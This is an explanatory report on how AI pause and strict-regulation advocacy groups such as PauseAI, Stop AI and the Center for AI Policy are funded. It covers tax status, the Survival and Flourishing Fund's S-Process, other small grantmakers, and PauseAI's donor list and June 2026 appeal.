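# How AI Pause and Strict-Regulation Groups Are Funded: Small Donors, Minor Grantmakers and Finances over Time

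## What these groups ask for, and the rules on paying for it

AI pause and strict-regulation groups are advocacy organisations that want governments to halt, ban or license the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most were founded in 2023 or later. They are small and rely on gifts and grants, and most have operated without money from the largest funder in AI safety.

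PauseAI began in 2023 as an online community of volunteers around its Dutch founder, Joep Meindertsma, and now coordinates national groups in more than fifteen countries. PauseAI US shares the name and has a similar message, but *one year of pauseai uk*, a 2026 review by the British chapter, describes it as fully independent of the others. Stop AI, a group in the San Francisco Bay Area, uses civil disobedience against AI companies. The Center for AI Policy lobbied the US Congress for about two years and closed in 2025 when its money ran out. ControlAI, which started in London, briefs legislators and campaigns to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities in all areas.

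### Three demands

The PauseAI groups want an international treaty to halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI systems. Under the version in PauseAI (2024), all UN member states would sign, and a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would approve large training runs and the release of models. The halt would apply to general systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's leading model of 2023. This covers any system that has more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, or could be expected by its developers to outperform GPT-4. Leading models passed that threshold long ago, so the 2024 wording would now set the limit well below the level of today's leading models. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, would stay legal.

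Under the pause proposal, training could resume once developers could guarantee safety and governments had the technology under democratic control. The proposal includes the possibility that nobody ever meets these conditions, in which case the pause would be permanent.

Stop AI demands a permanent ban on superintelligence, with no such provision for ending it. The ban is also narrower, since companies could keep improving their models as long as they stayed below the forbidden level. That level is hard to define, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

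The Center for AI Policy asked for the third measure, strict legislation on frontier models. Its model bill would have required developers to obtain a licence, required independent auditors to evaluate their systems, and given the government emergency powers. Under such a law, development continues, but an official can refuse a particular model. A national legislature can pass it without waiting for other countries.

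In practice the three overlap. PauseAI's treaty includes an international licensing scheme. In September 2026, as Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported, US senator Bernie Sanders unveiled a bill that combines all three. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and review processes in place, and have that regulator monitor frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Its definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is a much lower bar than the word usually suggests, so the ban might restrict development almost as early as a pause would.

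Not all of the groups expect to get what they ask for. PauseAI US tells donors that most of its benefit will probably come from making more moderate safety measures politically possible. The British chapter wants a global pause and is also campaigning for a law on AI developers' liability. Donations to a pause campaign may therefore help bring about regulation rather than a pause.

### What US tax status allows

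An American group that wants to influence legislation usually has to choose between two sections of the tax code, or set up two organisations.

Donors to a 501(c)(3) charity can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and foundations can support it with little paperwork. It must stay out of election campaigns entirely, but it may lobby within limits. By default, lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of its activities, a standard vague enough to worry cautious boards. Most charities can instead choose a test that counts only spending. Under that test, the lobbying allowance is 20% of the first $500,000 the charity spends on its mission each year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything above that, with the total allowance capped at $1 million. No more than a quarter of the allowance can go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the general public to contact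 legislators about specific legislation. A charity that spends $500,000 a year on its mission could therefore spend $100,000 on lobbying, including up to $25,000 on grassroots lobbying.

The limits restrict a volunteer movement less than they appear to. Under the spending test, an unpaid volunteer's visit to a member of Congress costs nothing and uses up none of the allowance, although staff time spent preparing it does. PauseAI US, a 501(c)(3), reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails to them. Under the definition of lobbying, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it, so a general call for a treaty that no one is yet negotiating mostly falls outside the limits. The limits do apply to asking Congress to vote for or against a bill.

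A 501(c)(4), formally a social welfare organisation, can lobby without limit and can do some election work, as long as election work is not its main activity. The Center for AI Policy took this form. Donors to a 501(c)(4) get no charitable deduction. For a donor who itemises deductions and pays a top rate of 32%, a $10,000 gift costs roughly $6,800 after tax if it goes to a charity, and the full $10,000 if it goes to a 501(c)(4). The difference matters most to wealthy donors. About nine in ten American filers take the standard deduction and get little or no tax benefit from giving to charity, so a group funded by $50 gifts loses little by being a 501(c)(4).

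A 501(c)(4) is at a greater disadvantage with institutional funders. A private foundation that pays for lobbying owes a penalty tax on the money. It can still make a grant to a 501(c)(4) for charitable work other than lobbying, but it must investigate the recipient beforehand, sign an agreement and collect reports on the spending. A similar rule applies to donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity. The donor pays in, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. Many sponsors refuse to fund 501(c)(4)s because they don't think the grants justify the work of checking how the money is spent. Employers' schemes for matching staff donations usually exclude them too.

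A former employee of the Center for AI Policy estimated, in a post-mortem published in 2025, that this puts about 38% of US giving out of reach. The arithmetic is about right. Giving USA, the standard annual estimate of American philanthropy, put total giving in 2024 at about $592 billion, including some $110 billion from foundations and $44 billion from corporations. Donor-advised funds paid out about $65 billion that year. Together the three come to $219 billion, or 37% of the total.

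However, 38% is a shaky measure of what a lobbying group loses. It treats all foundation money as closed to such groups, when some is open for educational work, and it counts all corporate gifts, including donated goods. The sum also mixes two ways of counting, because Giving USA records a donor-advised gift when the money enters the account, not when it leaves. For these reasons, 38% looks like an upper limit for American philanthropy as a whole, including churches and universities. AI safety money is much more concentrated in a few institutions, so the share that tax status makes hard to raise could easily be higher for a group in this field.

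Tax status does not fully explain why these groups are short of money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) judged grassroots groups very underfunded in both 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) money. Gates has a stake in this claim, having founded one such group, Humans in Control. But the charities among these groups are short of money too, which suggests that the missing tax deduction for 501(c)(4) donations is not the main obstacle. Humans in Control runs both kinds of organisation, a common arrangement in American advocacy. The charity pays for public education and training, and the 501(c)(4) pays for unrestricted lobbying.

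### Dutch and British forms

PauseAI's international body is a Dutch *stichting*, or foundation, which despite the English name need not have an endowment or make grants. *Foundation*, by the Netherlands Chamber of Commerce and Statistics Netherlands, describes a stichting as a legal entity that one or more people can set up for a social or non-profit cause, with any profits going to that cause. According to PauseAI Global's *Legal Information*, Stichting PauseAI was founded on 13 February 2024 and has since that day had ANBI status, the Dutch tax authority's recognition of a charity, which lets Dutch donors deduct their gifts. Its board members are unpaid, and it has committed to holding no more capital than its planned activities reasonably require. Its first bookkeeping period ran for almost two years, to the end of 2025, with an annual report due within six months after that.

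The British and American bodies are slightly older. PauseAI says that PauseAI UK Ltd was incorporated on 28 December 2023 and that PauseAI US registered as a nonprofit corporation in California on 24 January 2024. A British company is not a charity just because it makes no profit, and charity law in England and Wales does not accept changing the law as a charitable purpose. A group without charity status cannot claim Gift Aid, which adds 25p of government money to each pound a taxpayer gives.

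Americans generally cannot deduct a gift made directly to a Dutch or British organisation, even if it is a charity in its home country. The usual solution is a fiscal sponsor, a registered US charity that accepts the deductible gift and passes the money on, often for a fee. New American groups that do not yet have charity status also use fiscal sponsors.

### Runway and donor concentration

Two measures are useful for comparing organisations this small. Runway is how long a group can operate on the money it has at its current rate of spending. Donor concentration is the share of its income that comes from its largest donor.

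A group that spends $10,000 a month and has $60,000 in the bank has a runway of six months. If it took in $100,000 last year, $70,000 from one fund and $30,000 from a few hundred individuals, its donor concentration is 70%.

| | Fund renews | Fund leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Income per month | $8,333 | $2,500 |
| Spending per month | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Shortfall per month | $1,667 | $7,500 |
| Time until the $60,000 is gone | 36 months | 8 months |

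The runway is six months in both columns because the definition ignores future income. But the group can actually last three years in one case and eight months in the other, depending on one funder's decision. A group with the same budget and no donor providing more than 10% of its funding would not face such a sudden loss of income, though it would spend much more time asking for money.

PauseAI UK's staff and activities cost around £100,000 a year, and PauseAI Global paid for all of it until 2026, when the chapters began moving to raising their own funds. In a later appeal, PauseAI UK put its runway at around three months "at our minimal expenditure". Such qualifications matter in any appeal, because a group can report a longer runway by assuming that it will spend less.

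### The largest funder

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, gets most of its money from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In 2025 it gave about $400 million to AI safety in 226 published grants. The other main grantmakers and donor advisers together gave or directed roughly $150 million, so Coefficient Giving accounted for a little under three quarters of the total. These figures are rough because they leave out Coefficient Giving's unpublished grants and most gifts by individuals, and count some money twice where one funder gives through another.

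Coefficient Giving's share is probably falling as other funders grow. In 2026 it is expected to give about $1 billion, with $350 million coming through the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. At those amounts, Coefficient Giving would still supply more than half.

Coefficient Giving's average published AI safety grant in 2025 was about $1.8 million. From 2023 to mid-2026, PauseAI ran its whole international operation on a total of less than $600,000, a third of that average. The largest grants are far bigger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that Redwood Research, a technical safety nonprofit that Coefficient Giving supports, runs on a $36 million grant. Several pause and regulation groups have had to seek money instead from the Survival and Flourishing Fund,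 where appointed recommenders propose who gets grants. The fund gave about $35 million in all of 2025, split among 89 grants.

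## The Survival and Flourishing Fund and other small grantmakers

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grant rounds and publishes recommendations, but it does not pay the grants. The money comes from Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype and later co-founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. FLI also funded the two rounds of 2023, but Tallinn has been the only funder since then. He publishes a statement of priorities for each round but leaves most of the choices to a changing panel of recommenders.

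### From application to payment

Groups apply through an online form that is open all year. The deadline for the main 2026 round was 22 April, and later applications go into the next round. A nonprofit needs charity status or a fiscal sponsor that has it, so an informal volunteer group has to find a sponsor first.

The form is also a request for a speculation grant. Speculators, who are individuals picked by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, approve these requests throughout the year, and most successful applicants receive the money within about a month of approval. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* (2024) made the request compulsory, so a grant that had been a source of quick cash also became the usual way into the main round. In 2026 a group without a speculation grant by 6 May could enter only if a recommender added its application by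 hand. This seldom happens; according to the fund, over 95% of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

A speculation grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is an advance on the main grant. If the main recommendation is larger than the advance, SFF subtracts the advance from it. If it is smaller, the group keeps the advance and gets nothing more. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a speculation grant of $520,000 and a main recommendation of $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which works on American AI laws, so the group receives $520,000. Many other groups had advances of only $10,000 or $20,000.

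The recommenders then go through the applications. There were twelve of them in 2025. They have to skim every application that has a speculation grant, but they need not evaluate each one fully. For the groups they consider worth funding, they enter how much good each further dollar would do, which economists call a marginal utility function. Suppose that a recommender has $300,000 to direct and rates two groups like this:

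| Value of each dollar | First $100,000 | Second $100,000 | Third $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Group B | 6 | 5 | 2 |

The software allocates each $100,000 where its value is highest. It funds group A's first $100,000 (10), then group B's first (6) and second (5), which uses up the $300,000. Group B gets twice as much as group A, although the recommender thinks group A has the best use for the first dollar. Another $100,000 would go to group A.

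The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) explains that when there are several recommenders, the software allocates some money on behalf of one, then some on behalf of the next, and so on. In that round, the recommenders looked at the resulting table, voted on which applications to discuss and revised their valuations until the numbers were finalized at the last meeting. SFF calls the whole procedure the S-Process, short for "Simulation Process".

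Tallinn also assigns values, but to the recommenders, based on how useful he thinks it would be to let each of them direct another dollar. A recommender whose judgement he trusts more can therefore direct more money than others on the same panel.

The design favours strong enthusiasm over broad approval. A campaign that eleven recommenders consider worthless can still get a grant if the twelfth ranks it first. Recommenders can object publicly, but this does not block the grant. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for the biotechnology company Ovelle Bio despite public objections from at least two recommenders. Since 2024 SFF has also used a simulated "synthetic mean recommender", which averages the recommenders' values and so helps groups that many of them like moderately. It accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended in 2025.

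Tallinn makes the final decisions and can adjust the amounts, drop a grant that is too difficult to arrange, or fund something the panel did not endorse. In late 2023, before the round was over, Tallinn gave $1 million to Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023). The panel's figure for the group was $223,000.

### Tracks and matching pledges

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has divided its recommenders into three panels, called tracks, since 2024, according to its *S-Process Tracks*. The Main Track has six members. The Freedom Track has three, who look for ways to stop AI from concentrating authority in governments or companies. The Fairness Track also has three and focuses on AI that helps people who have little power. Applicants can flag their application for either of the special tracks, but all twelve recommenders receive every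 eligible application. A group's total is the sum of the amounts from the tracks and the synthetic mean recommender.

The tracks' budgets are loose. SFF expected the Freedom Track to recommend $2 million to $4 million in 2025, but its three members recommended $14 million. The six members of the Main Track recommended $15 million, and the Fairness Track recommended $1.8 million.

Since 2025, a group has been able to take some or all of its grant as a matching pledge, in which Tallinn promises to add a set amount for each dollar the group raises elsewhere, up to a ceiling and before a deadline. The group chooses the deadline and the rate, which can range from 25 cents to $4 per outside dollar.

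Take a group with a pledge of $60,000 at a rate of $2 per dollar:

- If supporters give $5,000 before the deadline, Tallinn adds $10,000 and the group loses the other $50,000 of the pledge.
- If they give $20,000, Tallinn adds $40,000 and the group has $60,000 in all.
- If they give $30,000, the group collects the whole pledge and has $90,000.
- If they give $40,000, it has $100,000, because the pledge has run out and the last $10,000 attracts nothing.

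The rate also determines how much the group depends on Tallinn. If he gives *r* dollars per outside dollar, he provides *r*/(1 + *r*) of the combined money until the pledge runs out. His share is 20% at the lowest rate, 50% at one-to-one and 80% at the highest. A low rate reduces this dependence but makes the pledge harder to collect. To receive the full $60,000, the group would need $240,000 in outside gifts at the lowest rate and only $15,000 at the highest.

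Groups that accept a pledge get a boost in the calculation, because the software also counts the effect of the outside money. In 2025, 29 groups took pledges worth $8.8 million, but none of the pause groups got one. Pledges should suit campaigns that already rely on individual gifts, since they give supporters a reason to donate before a certain date.

### What pause and regulation groups received

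SFF recommended about $29.7 million in grants over two rounds in 2023, $19 million in 2024 and $34.3 million in 2025. By one count, 86% of the 2025 money was for AI. Much of the rest went to biology, including $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA. SFF expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026, but that included $6 million to $12 million for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement.

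Very little of this has gone to groups that ask for a pause or strict legislation. The table shows the recommendations in each round, along with those of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn also funded.

| Round | All recipients | PauseAI | PauseAI US | Stop AI | ControlAI | Center for AI Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFF, first half of 2023 | $20.5m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
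| SFF, second half of 2023 | $9.2m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightspeed Grants, 2023 | $9.6m | $20,000 | $88,900 (to its founder) | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| SFF, 2024 | $19.0m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $288,000 |
| SFF, 2025 | $34.3m | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the only SFF recommendation for any of these groups, $288,000 for the Center for AI Policy. The Main Track supplied $185,000, the Freedom Track $64,000 and the synthetic mean recommender $39,000. The total is about a third of one percent of the $83 million that SFF recommended over the four rounds. The groups' results for 2026 are unknown. SFF expected to announce its main-round recommendations in September 2026 and to pay the money before the end of the year.

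Some of the zeros are weak evidence of what recommenders thought. In early 2023 the groups either did not exist yet or were too new to have gone through a full round. In late 2023 Lightspeed made its decisions first, and SFF took the amounts into account to avoid overfunding groups that had applied to both. The Center for AI Policy closed during 2025, which may fully explain its zero that year. The zeros for the PauseAI groups, Stop AI and ControlAI in 2024 and 2025 are stronger evidence. With no SFF recommendation in 2024, PauseAI US had to appeal to individual donors. But SFF publishes only the names of groups it recommends, so a zero can mean either that it rejected a group or that the group did not apply.

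A group with a zero may also have received a small speculation grant. SFF's published total for 2025 includes $0.59 million in such advances beyond the final recommendations. The listed groups' excess amounts add up to exactly that figure, so the total excludes advances to groups that then got no recommendation.

A larger budget would probably not have changed the result in 2025. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) describes a simulation of how the same recommenders would have spent another $5 million or $15 million. None of the pause groups' legal entities is on the resulting list, even with the larger sum, which would have increased the round by 44%. However, the list leaves out the smallest amounts and mostly names the receiving charities, so a project with a fiscal sponsor may appear only under the sponsor's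 name.

SFF's recommenders have been willing to fund advocates of a halt. In 2025 they recommended $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit whose leaders call for an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. The Freedom Track accounted for 97% of that amount. The Main Track recommended only $46,000, although two of its six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, run MIRI.

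The recommenders also support lobbying groups. In the same round, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit, got $772,000, and Encode, which campaigns for state AI laws, got $516,000. The Center for AI Policy, which had a professional staff in Washington, was closer to these organisations than to a protest movement. On this record, SFF money has gone to established institutes and professional lobbyists, and no volunteer protest group has yet received a main-round recommendation.

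### Lightspeed Grants, Manifund and FLI

Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the online forum LessWrong, organised Lightspeed Grants in 2023. Lightspeed worked much like SFF but had its own recommenders and made many more small grants. Its recommendations ranged from $1,000 to $493,000, and many went to individuals, whom SFF can fund only through a sponsor. It often split a grant into two parts. Holly Elmore, who went on to found PauseAI US, was to get $88,900, with $69,900 of it in the first part. Another $30,000 went to a project called Colbourn AGI Moratorium. With PauseAI's $20,000, work towards a moratorium received $138,900, or 1.4% of Lightspeed's total. SFF itself was giving this work nothing at the time.

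Lightspeed no longer makes grants. Lightcone now uses the same technology in a new platform, Lightcone Commons, which completed its first round in 2026. Several funders use it together, and none has to commit money in advance. They can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators, who can recommend any organisation in the world, even one that has not applied. Funders who want the same project share its cost in proportion to what each gives in the round. For example, if one gives $3 million in total and another gives $1 million, they pay $30,000 and $10,000 towards a $40,000 grant. Funders also pay a 5% fee, and evaluators receive two fifths of it.

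Lightcone Commons has easier entry conditions for a new campaign than SFF does. According to its *Apply for funding*, individuals and companies can apply as well as charities, and it offers to act as fiscal sponsor for individuals whose work qualifies as charitable. Because there are several funders, a group also need not depend on Tallinn's priorities, although it still has to convince at least one funder.

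Manifund is a donation website that still operates, and Lightcone Commons takes applications from it. Applicants publish a proposal and the minimum they need, and anyone can read it, comment and pledge money. Applicants get the money if pledges reach the minimum. Manifund also gives some people, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit, so one person can approve a grant in days. Most grants are in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. A pause campaign has to persuade donors or a regrantor to fund it, but it doesn't need a committee's approval.

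FLI published the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which makes it look like the pause groups' most natural ally among the grantmakers. But in the SFF round later that year, it gave four policy and research organisations between $162,000 and $769,000 each, and gave nothing to pause campaigns. FLI now makes grants outside the SFF rounds. It runs competitions, with deadlines and published criteria, on themes it sets, and it arranges some grants directly with recipients. Direct grants depend mostly on whether FLI's staff know a group and want to work with it.

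### Planning around an annual round

SFF ran two rounds in 2023 and has run one main round a year since. In 2026, an applicant that met the April deadline could expect an answer in about five months and the money within about eight. One that applied in May had to wait for the next round and, if SFF keeps to the same calendar, will get an answer in September 2027, sixteen months later. A group with only enough money for six months cannot wait that long. A speculation grant can arrive much sooner, but $10,000 or $20,000 lasts only a month or two for a group that spends $10,000 a month.

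SFF promises no renewals and warns that past funding does not indicate a future recommendation, so grantees that want more money have to apply again in the next round. Unsuccessful applicants get no feedback, so a rejected campaign cannot find out whether the recommenders disliked its strategy, doubted its team or only skimmed its application.

The fund acknowledges that results depend on who reviews the applications. The 2024 Main Track recommenders who agreed to be named were Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan, and none of them is among the four named for 2025. From 2024 to 2025, the recommendation for the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls on AI, rose from $142,000 to $1.6 million, and MIRI's rose from $54,000 to $1.6 million. The recommendation for the Center for AI Safety fell from $1.1 million to $289,000, although the round's total grew by 80%. The groups'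 plans and needs also changed, so the new panel explains only part of these shifts.

Comparing tracks within a single round removes that problem, since all the recommenders had the same applications. In 2025 the Main Track recommended $1.4 million for SecureDNA and the Freedom Track recommended $77,000. For PIBBSS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, the Main Track recommended $12,000 and the Freedom Track $1 million. These gaps may overstate the disagreement, because once one track has funded a group well, more money from another track is worth less. They are still large enough that a small campaign's funding could depend on one or two people.

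The average SFF grant in 2025 was a little under $400,000, enough to pay for PauseAI UK's staff and activities for about three years. A grant of that size would also make Tallinn by far the group's largest donor. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that Tallinn's wealth is heavily exposed to AI, which would put his giving at risk, apart from any conflict of interest. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink SFF's rounds just as donors who work at those companies cut their own giving.

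## PauseAI: an international foundation with one large donor

PauseAI's international body, a Dutch foundation also known as PauseAI Global, received no main-round recommendation from SFF through the end of 2025. For its first two years it relied mainly on gifts from individuals, and almost everyone who worked for it was unpaid. In September 2025 FLI gave it more money than all its other donors combined, and the foundation hired professional staff. Nine months later its leaders warned that its money would last only until October 2026.

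### Two years on very little money

Meindertsma opened a server on the chat platform Discord in May 2023. Only a handful of people came to the first protest that month, according to da Rui and Fournes in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI's funding appeal of June 2026. Volunteers in other countries then began handing out flyers or contacting politicians on their own initiative, and some of their groups grew into national chapters. None of this cost much. On an early donation page, PauseAI wrote that it did not yet have enough money to employ anyone full-time.

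PauseAI registered as a foundation in February 2024, which gave it a legal body that could hold money and apply for grants. That November it had about €90,000 in the bank. It described its spending as very low. If no more money came in, it planned to hire one organising director, hold a protest at the Paris AI summit of February 2025, and spend the rest on volunteers' projects. The next person it wanted to hire was a social media director. It wanted at least half a million in new funding before hiring a policy director.

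By then PauseAI had put more than €40,000 into microgrants, which pay for volunteers' events, videos and similar work. Each microgrant is typically under €2,000, so the money probably covered more than twenty projects. Google also gave PauseAI $10,000 a month in free advertising, although the group has protested outside Google DeepMind's offices.

PauseAI's 2024 Manifund fundraiser, *Help the largest AI activist group grow*, offered local organisers a stipend of up to €2,100 a year, the most that a Dutch organisation can pay a volunteer tax-free. That comes to about €5 an hour for the expected eight hours a week. In return, an organiser had to hold at least six events a year, including at least three aimed at outside impact, such as a protest or a letter-writing session.

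PauseAI told Manifund's donors that about 80% of its funding came from individuals, though not necessarily through many small gifts. The fundraiser's target was €42,000, enough to fund twenty organisers for a year. Greg Colbourn, who thinks survival depends on a global moratorium, then gave $90,000 before fees, about twice the target. PauseAI could use the surplus to hire staff. His gift was nearly as large as the foundation's bank balance in November 2024.

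### The FLI grant

PauseAI had more than 600 members and chapters in 13 countries when it announced the grant from FLI in September 2025. It promised to be "bigger, better, and louder than ever before" and advertised four paid jobs: a policy director, a community manager, and leaders for the British and French chapters. The announcement omitted the amount, which PauseAI's donor list gives as €422,961. This was almost exactly $500,000 at that month's exchange rate, so FLI probably sent a round sum in dollars.

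PauseAI's tax status makes giving easier for American institutions than for most of its own supporters. It has an equivalency determination, which certifies that a foreign charity is comparable to an American public charity. This spares US foundations and donor-advised funds much of the checking that a foreign grant would otherwise require. Individual donors outside the Netherlands have more trouble getting tax relief. According to PauseAI, British, German and Canadian donors have to give through an intermediary to get it, and Norwegian donors can't get it.

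FLI also supports the separate American group. The Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant for raising public awareness and building community engagement. The grant is not part of the Dutch foundation's income.

### The donor list

PauseAI publishes the names of its largest donors and the amounts they gave. On 2 December 2025 the list came to €715,000.

| Donor | Amount | Share of total | Share without FLI |
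|---|---|---|---|
| FLI | €422,961 | 59.2% | – |
| Greg Colbourn | €95,000 | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Conjointly | €83,000 | 11.6% | 28.4% |
| SFF | €9,463 | 1.3% | 3.2% |
| All others | €104,576 | 14.6% | 35.8% |
| Total | €715,000 | 100% | €292,039 |

FLI had therefore given about 59% of the money PauseAI had raised. Excluding FLI's grant, PauseAI had raised €292,039 since May 2023, or roughly €9,400 a month. At that rate, it would have taken almost four years to raise as much as FLI gave in one grant.

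Two donors, Colbourn and the market research company Conjointly, provided 61% of the rest of the money. If either had stopped giving before September 2025, PauseAI would have lost about a third of its income, but it could have carried on because it had so few paid staff.

The share from individuals also fell, from about 80% in 2024 to at most 28% of the running total by December 2025. It would be 28% only if every donor in the "all others" row were an individual.

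SFF's €9,463 was about $10,000 at 2024 exchange rates, so it was probably a speculation grant with no main-round recommendation after it.

The list does not make clear how much came from small gifts. PauseAI describes it as a list of its largest donors, and the named entries add up to roughly the whole €715,000, so the total probably excludes small gifts. If it does include them, they make up at most the 15% in the "all others" row, and probably much less.

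A December 2025 campaign gives some idea of how much small donors contribute to PauseAI. The group wanted €21,000 to pay ten volunteers a stipend in 2026, and some supporters promised to match other people's gifts until the total reached the target. Forty-six donations brought in €10,608, an average of €231. If this figure excludes the matching money, the match would have doubled it to €21,216, just enough to reach the target. PauseAI would need more than 1,800 donations averaging €231 to replace the FLI grant.

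### Paid staff, the London march and the Brussels conference

PauseAI changed its leadership in December 2025. Maxime Fournes is now chief executive, and Meindertsma still chairs the board. Fournes had worked in deep learning for about ten years, then spent two years as an unpaid full-time volunteer, mostly building the French chapter. PauseAI's direction had previously been shaped by a leadership team of around twenty people, with different members at each meeting. A small paid team, including directors for organising and communications, replaced it, and PauseAI also hired organisers in several countries. The national chapters run most of their own work, but the central organisation can revoke their licence to use the name.

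In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in one of the best-known events of this period. PauseAI organised the march with groups that focus on the harms AI already causes, and calls it the largest AI safety protest up to that time. The BBC and MIT Technology Review covered it.

Accounts of the citizens' assembly after the march differ. In the appeal, da Rui and Fournes write that people who had come because of present-day harms converged on the demand for a pause "of their own accord". A participant disputed this in a reply to the appeal, writing that people discussed their concerns at tables of about eight, and someone from each table then read out a list. Extinction was on several lists, but only because some people had arrived already worried about it. The organising groups had agreed on the demand for a pause before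 the march began. The participant was considering a donation to PauseAI but was troubled that its speaker at the march had not mentioned the risk of extinction.

PauseAI held its second PauseCon, a training conference for volunteers, in Brussels. It had planned the event for December 2025. About eighty people from fifteen countries came, compared with just over fifty at the first, in London in 2025. PauseAI says that some of them founded a Belgian chapter within weeks. It also called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February.

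PauseAI's conference inside the Parliament had a more political purpose. Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the European Parliament (MEP), co-hosted it, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the main speech. Eight of the Parliament's 720 members attended. PauseAI claims in its appeal that the conference prompted a suggestion from Brando Benifei, one of the two MEPs who led the Parliament's work on the EU's AI Act. Benifei suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI so that it could restrict development beyond certain levels of capability. Adopting this would be a step towards what PauseAI wants.

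Most of PauseAI's other results are also self-reported. It reports that twelve chapters took part in a campaign around the India AI Impact Summit of February 2026 and that supporters sent thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries. It also says that around 200 people apply to volunteer each month and that its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. These figures measure activity, not whether any politician changed position. PauseAI had no count of participants in its email campaigns until it introduced a new emailing tool in 2026.

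It is also unclear how much of this the FLI grant paid for. Da Rui and Fournes acknowledge that most of the public events of early 2026 were planned before the new leadership arrived, and that the chapters carried them out. The new central team provided staff, money and contacts. February's events are therefore better evidence of what the chapters could do with some central support than of what the new structure added.

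### The appeal of June 2026

PauseAI's money, including the FLI grant, was due to run out about thirteen months after the grant was announced. The appeal to donors set out three possible budgets.

| Budget per year | What it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $300,000 | The executive team and two PauseCon conferences of the current size |
| About $1 million | An operations director, two regional organisers, a policy director and a fundraising director; larger conferences; more support for chapters; new chapters in Asia |
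| About $3.5 million | Five regional organisers instead of two; public affairs staff in places such as the UK and the EU; a content team; a chief of staff; paid campaigns; about ten times as much money for chapters |

The lowest budget in the appeal, labelled "survival", is higher than PauseAI's average spending so far, which was at most $200,000 a year by the appeal's figures. In late 2024 PauseAI could have continued with no new income, because it had hardly any salaries to pay. The grant let it do more but also gave it fixed costs, and it had no second grant of that size to cover them.

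The middle budget includes a policy director, a job that PauseAI had already advertised when it announced the FLI grant, and the fundraising director, whose work would ensure that PauseAI was "never again one grant away from closing". PauseAI would therefore need several large gifts before it could afford the person meant to reduce its dependence on them. If FLI gave another $500,000 towards a $1 million budget, it would still be supplying half of the money.

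Da Rui and Fournes base their case to donors on politicians' incentives. A policy group such as ControlAI may convince a legislator that AI could be catastrophic, they argue, but the legislator will still do nothing if no voters seem to care. Acting means fighting a powerful industry for no political reward. They saw an example at the Brussels conference, where the MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public support. An organised group of concerned voters would make it safer for politicians like Bricmont to act.

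They also argue that the money is needed early, because a crisis might briefly make a treaty possible and only a movement that already existed could take advantage of that opportunity. Fournes puts the chance of building a large and effective movement in under two years at more than 80%, given ten times the resources, or about $2 million a year based on PauseAI's past average. The estimate does not cover whether the movement would bring about a pause.

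Someone at CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, replied that PauseAI was well worth funding but doubted that politicians always need public pressure, since the US government had recently banned Fable, a model made by Anthropic, without any visible movement demanding it. Fournes accepted that governments sometimes act without such pressure, but argued that a lasting international treaty is different because it would go against the interests of both the industry and governments. Fournes added that when one leader imposes a ban overnight, another can undo it just as quickly. This claim is more modest and more plausible, but it also means that donors have to value PauseAI mainly for its effect on a treaty that may be years away.

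The same person later suggested that PauseAI's main problem was a poor reputation, citing an FLI statement against superintelligence that had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. Fournes attributed the difference mostly to money. FLI spent $17 million in 2024, and ControlAI's budget is about ten times PauseAI's. But Fournes also said that some prominent scientists keep their distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position, which more money might not change.

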